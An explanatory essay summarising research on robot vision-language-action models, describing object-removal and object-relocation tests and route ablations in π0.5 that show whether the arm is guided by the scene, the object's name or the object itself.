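*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that removed the target from a real table. The researchers put out a single object, such as ketchup, and asked for a different one, such as mustard. The right response was to pick up nothing, but three well-known models picked up the wrong object, often more than 75% of the time. In a larger test, π0.5 correctly refused in about 40% of trials and the other standard models in 10% to 15%.

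The test shows that the instruction had little effect on whether these robots grasped, but it doesn't show that they value grasping. They had learned the task from 2,000 demonstrations, each with one object on the table and an instruction that named it. Every demonstration ended with the object in a bin, so the robots had no example of refusing to copy. Because the test had only one object to pick up, it can't show whether they would have chosen the mustard if both objects had been there.

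Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the requested object in the scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested six models on five LIBERO tasks. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now was. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the requested object at its new position in 42 of 200 runs.

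This rules out the object's current position as the main guide for these models, but either the familiar scene or the object's name could trigger the movement to the old place. To find out which, the researchers left the scene unchanged and requested a different object in it.

| What guides the arm | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | the old place | the place for the scene's original task |
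| The object's name | the old place | where the new object was in its own training scenes |
| The object itself | the object's new place | where the new object is now |

Three models went to the location for the original task, so their movements depended on the scene. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Instructions affected these three models' movements, but mainly by determining which location from training they went to.

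Deleting the object could not have separated these explanations. With the object gone, the scene and the name both still lead to the old place, and a robot guided by the object has no correct place to go. If the robot stopped, it could be because its goal was missing, it had lost a cue, or the scene was unfamiliar. When the object is moved instead, each explanation predicts a different destination, so the arm's position is evidence for one over the others. For the same reason, Pong agents that follow the opponent are easier to identify when the opponent is in the wrong place than when it is invisible.

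Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast inside π0.5. The instruction can influence its movements directly, or through the image by helping the network find the named object. They blocked each route in turn, which ablates internal connections rather than an input. With the object in its usual place, the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 runs when the direct route was blocked. Removing one route revealed almost nothing in this scene because both directed the arm to the same place. With the object moved, blocking the direct route raised the number of successful reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, by a stricter count than the one that gave 42. Blocking the route through the image lowered the number to 0.

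A robot may also miss a moved object because it can't find it or can't reach that far. In another set of tasks, π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30. But inability can't be the whole explanation, because successful reaches in the main relocation test rose from 22.0% to 52.6% when Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, without any retraining. For some objects, such as the barbecue sauce, neither correction helped, and there was little sign that the network had matched the name to the right bottle. The arm returns to the old place in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its movement whether the robot failed to find the object or found it and went elsewhere.
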